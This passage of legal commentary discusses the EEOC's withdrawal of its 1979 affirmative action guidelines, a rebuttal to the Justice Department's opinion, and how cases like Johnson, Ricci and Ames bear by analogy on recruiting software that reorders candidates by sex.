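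Former EEOC officials and other practitioners published a rebuttal on July 1 arguing that the Justice Department's opinion is legally flawed and could mislead employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. An employer with a carefully documented plan can still cite *Johnson* in court, but it would be contradicting the stated views of the agencies that enforce the statute, and the Supreme Court has become much more skeptical of racial preferences since 1987.

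The 1979 guidelines never suited a vendor's default setting, because they called for each employer to analyze its own workforce first. Their withdrawal therefore changes less for software like LinkedIn's than for an employer that requests a constraint as part of its own plan. *Ames* matters more to the vendor's clients. An employer could interview from LinkedIn's reordered results without knowing that the software had used candidates' sex to produce them.

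The decisions that both sides cite (*Ricci*, *Weber*, *Johnson*, *Ames* and the banding cases) concern exams, promotions and training places. None involved software that reorders candidates to meet a minimum, so they apply to a representation constraint only by analogy. The analogy is closest where an employer gives applicants a scored test and then changes their order by race or sex, which the 1991 Act forbids in nearly those words. It is weakest for a search of people who have not applied, where an employer could at least argue that there was no test to alter.
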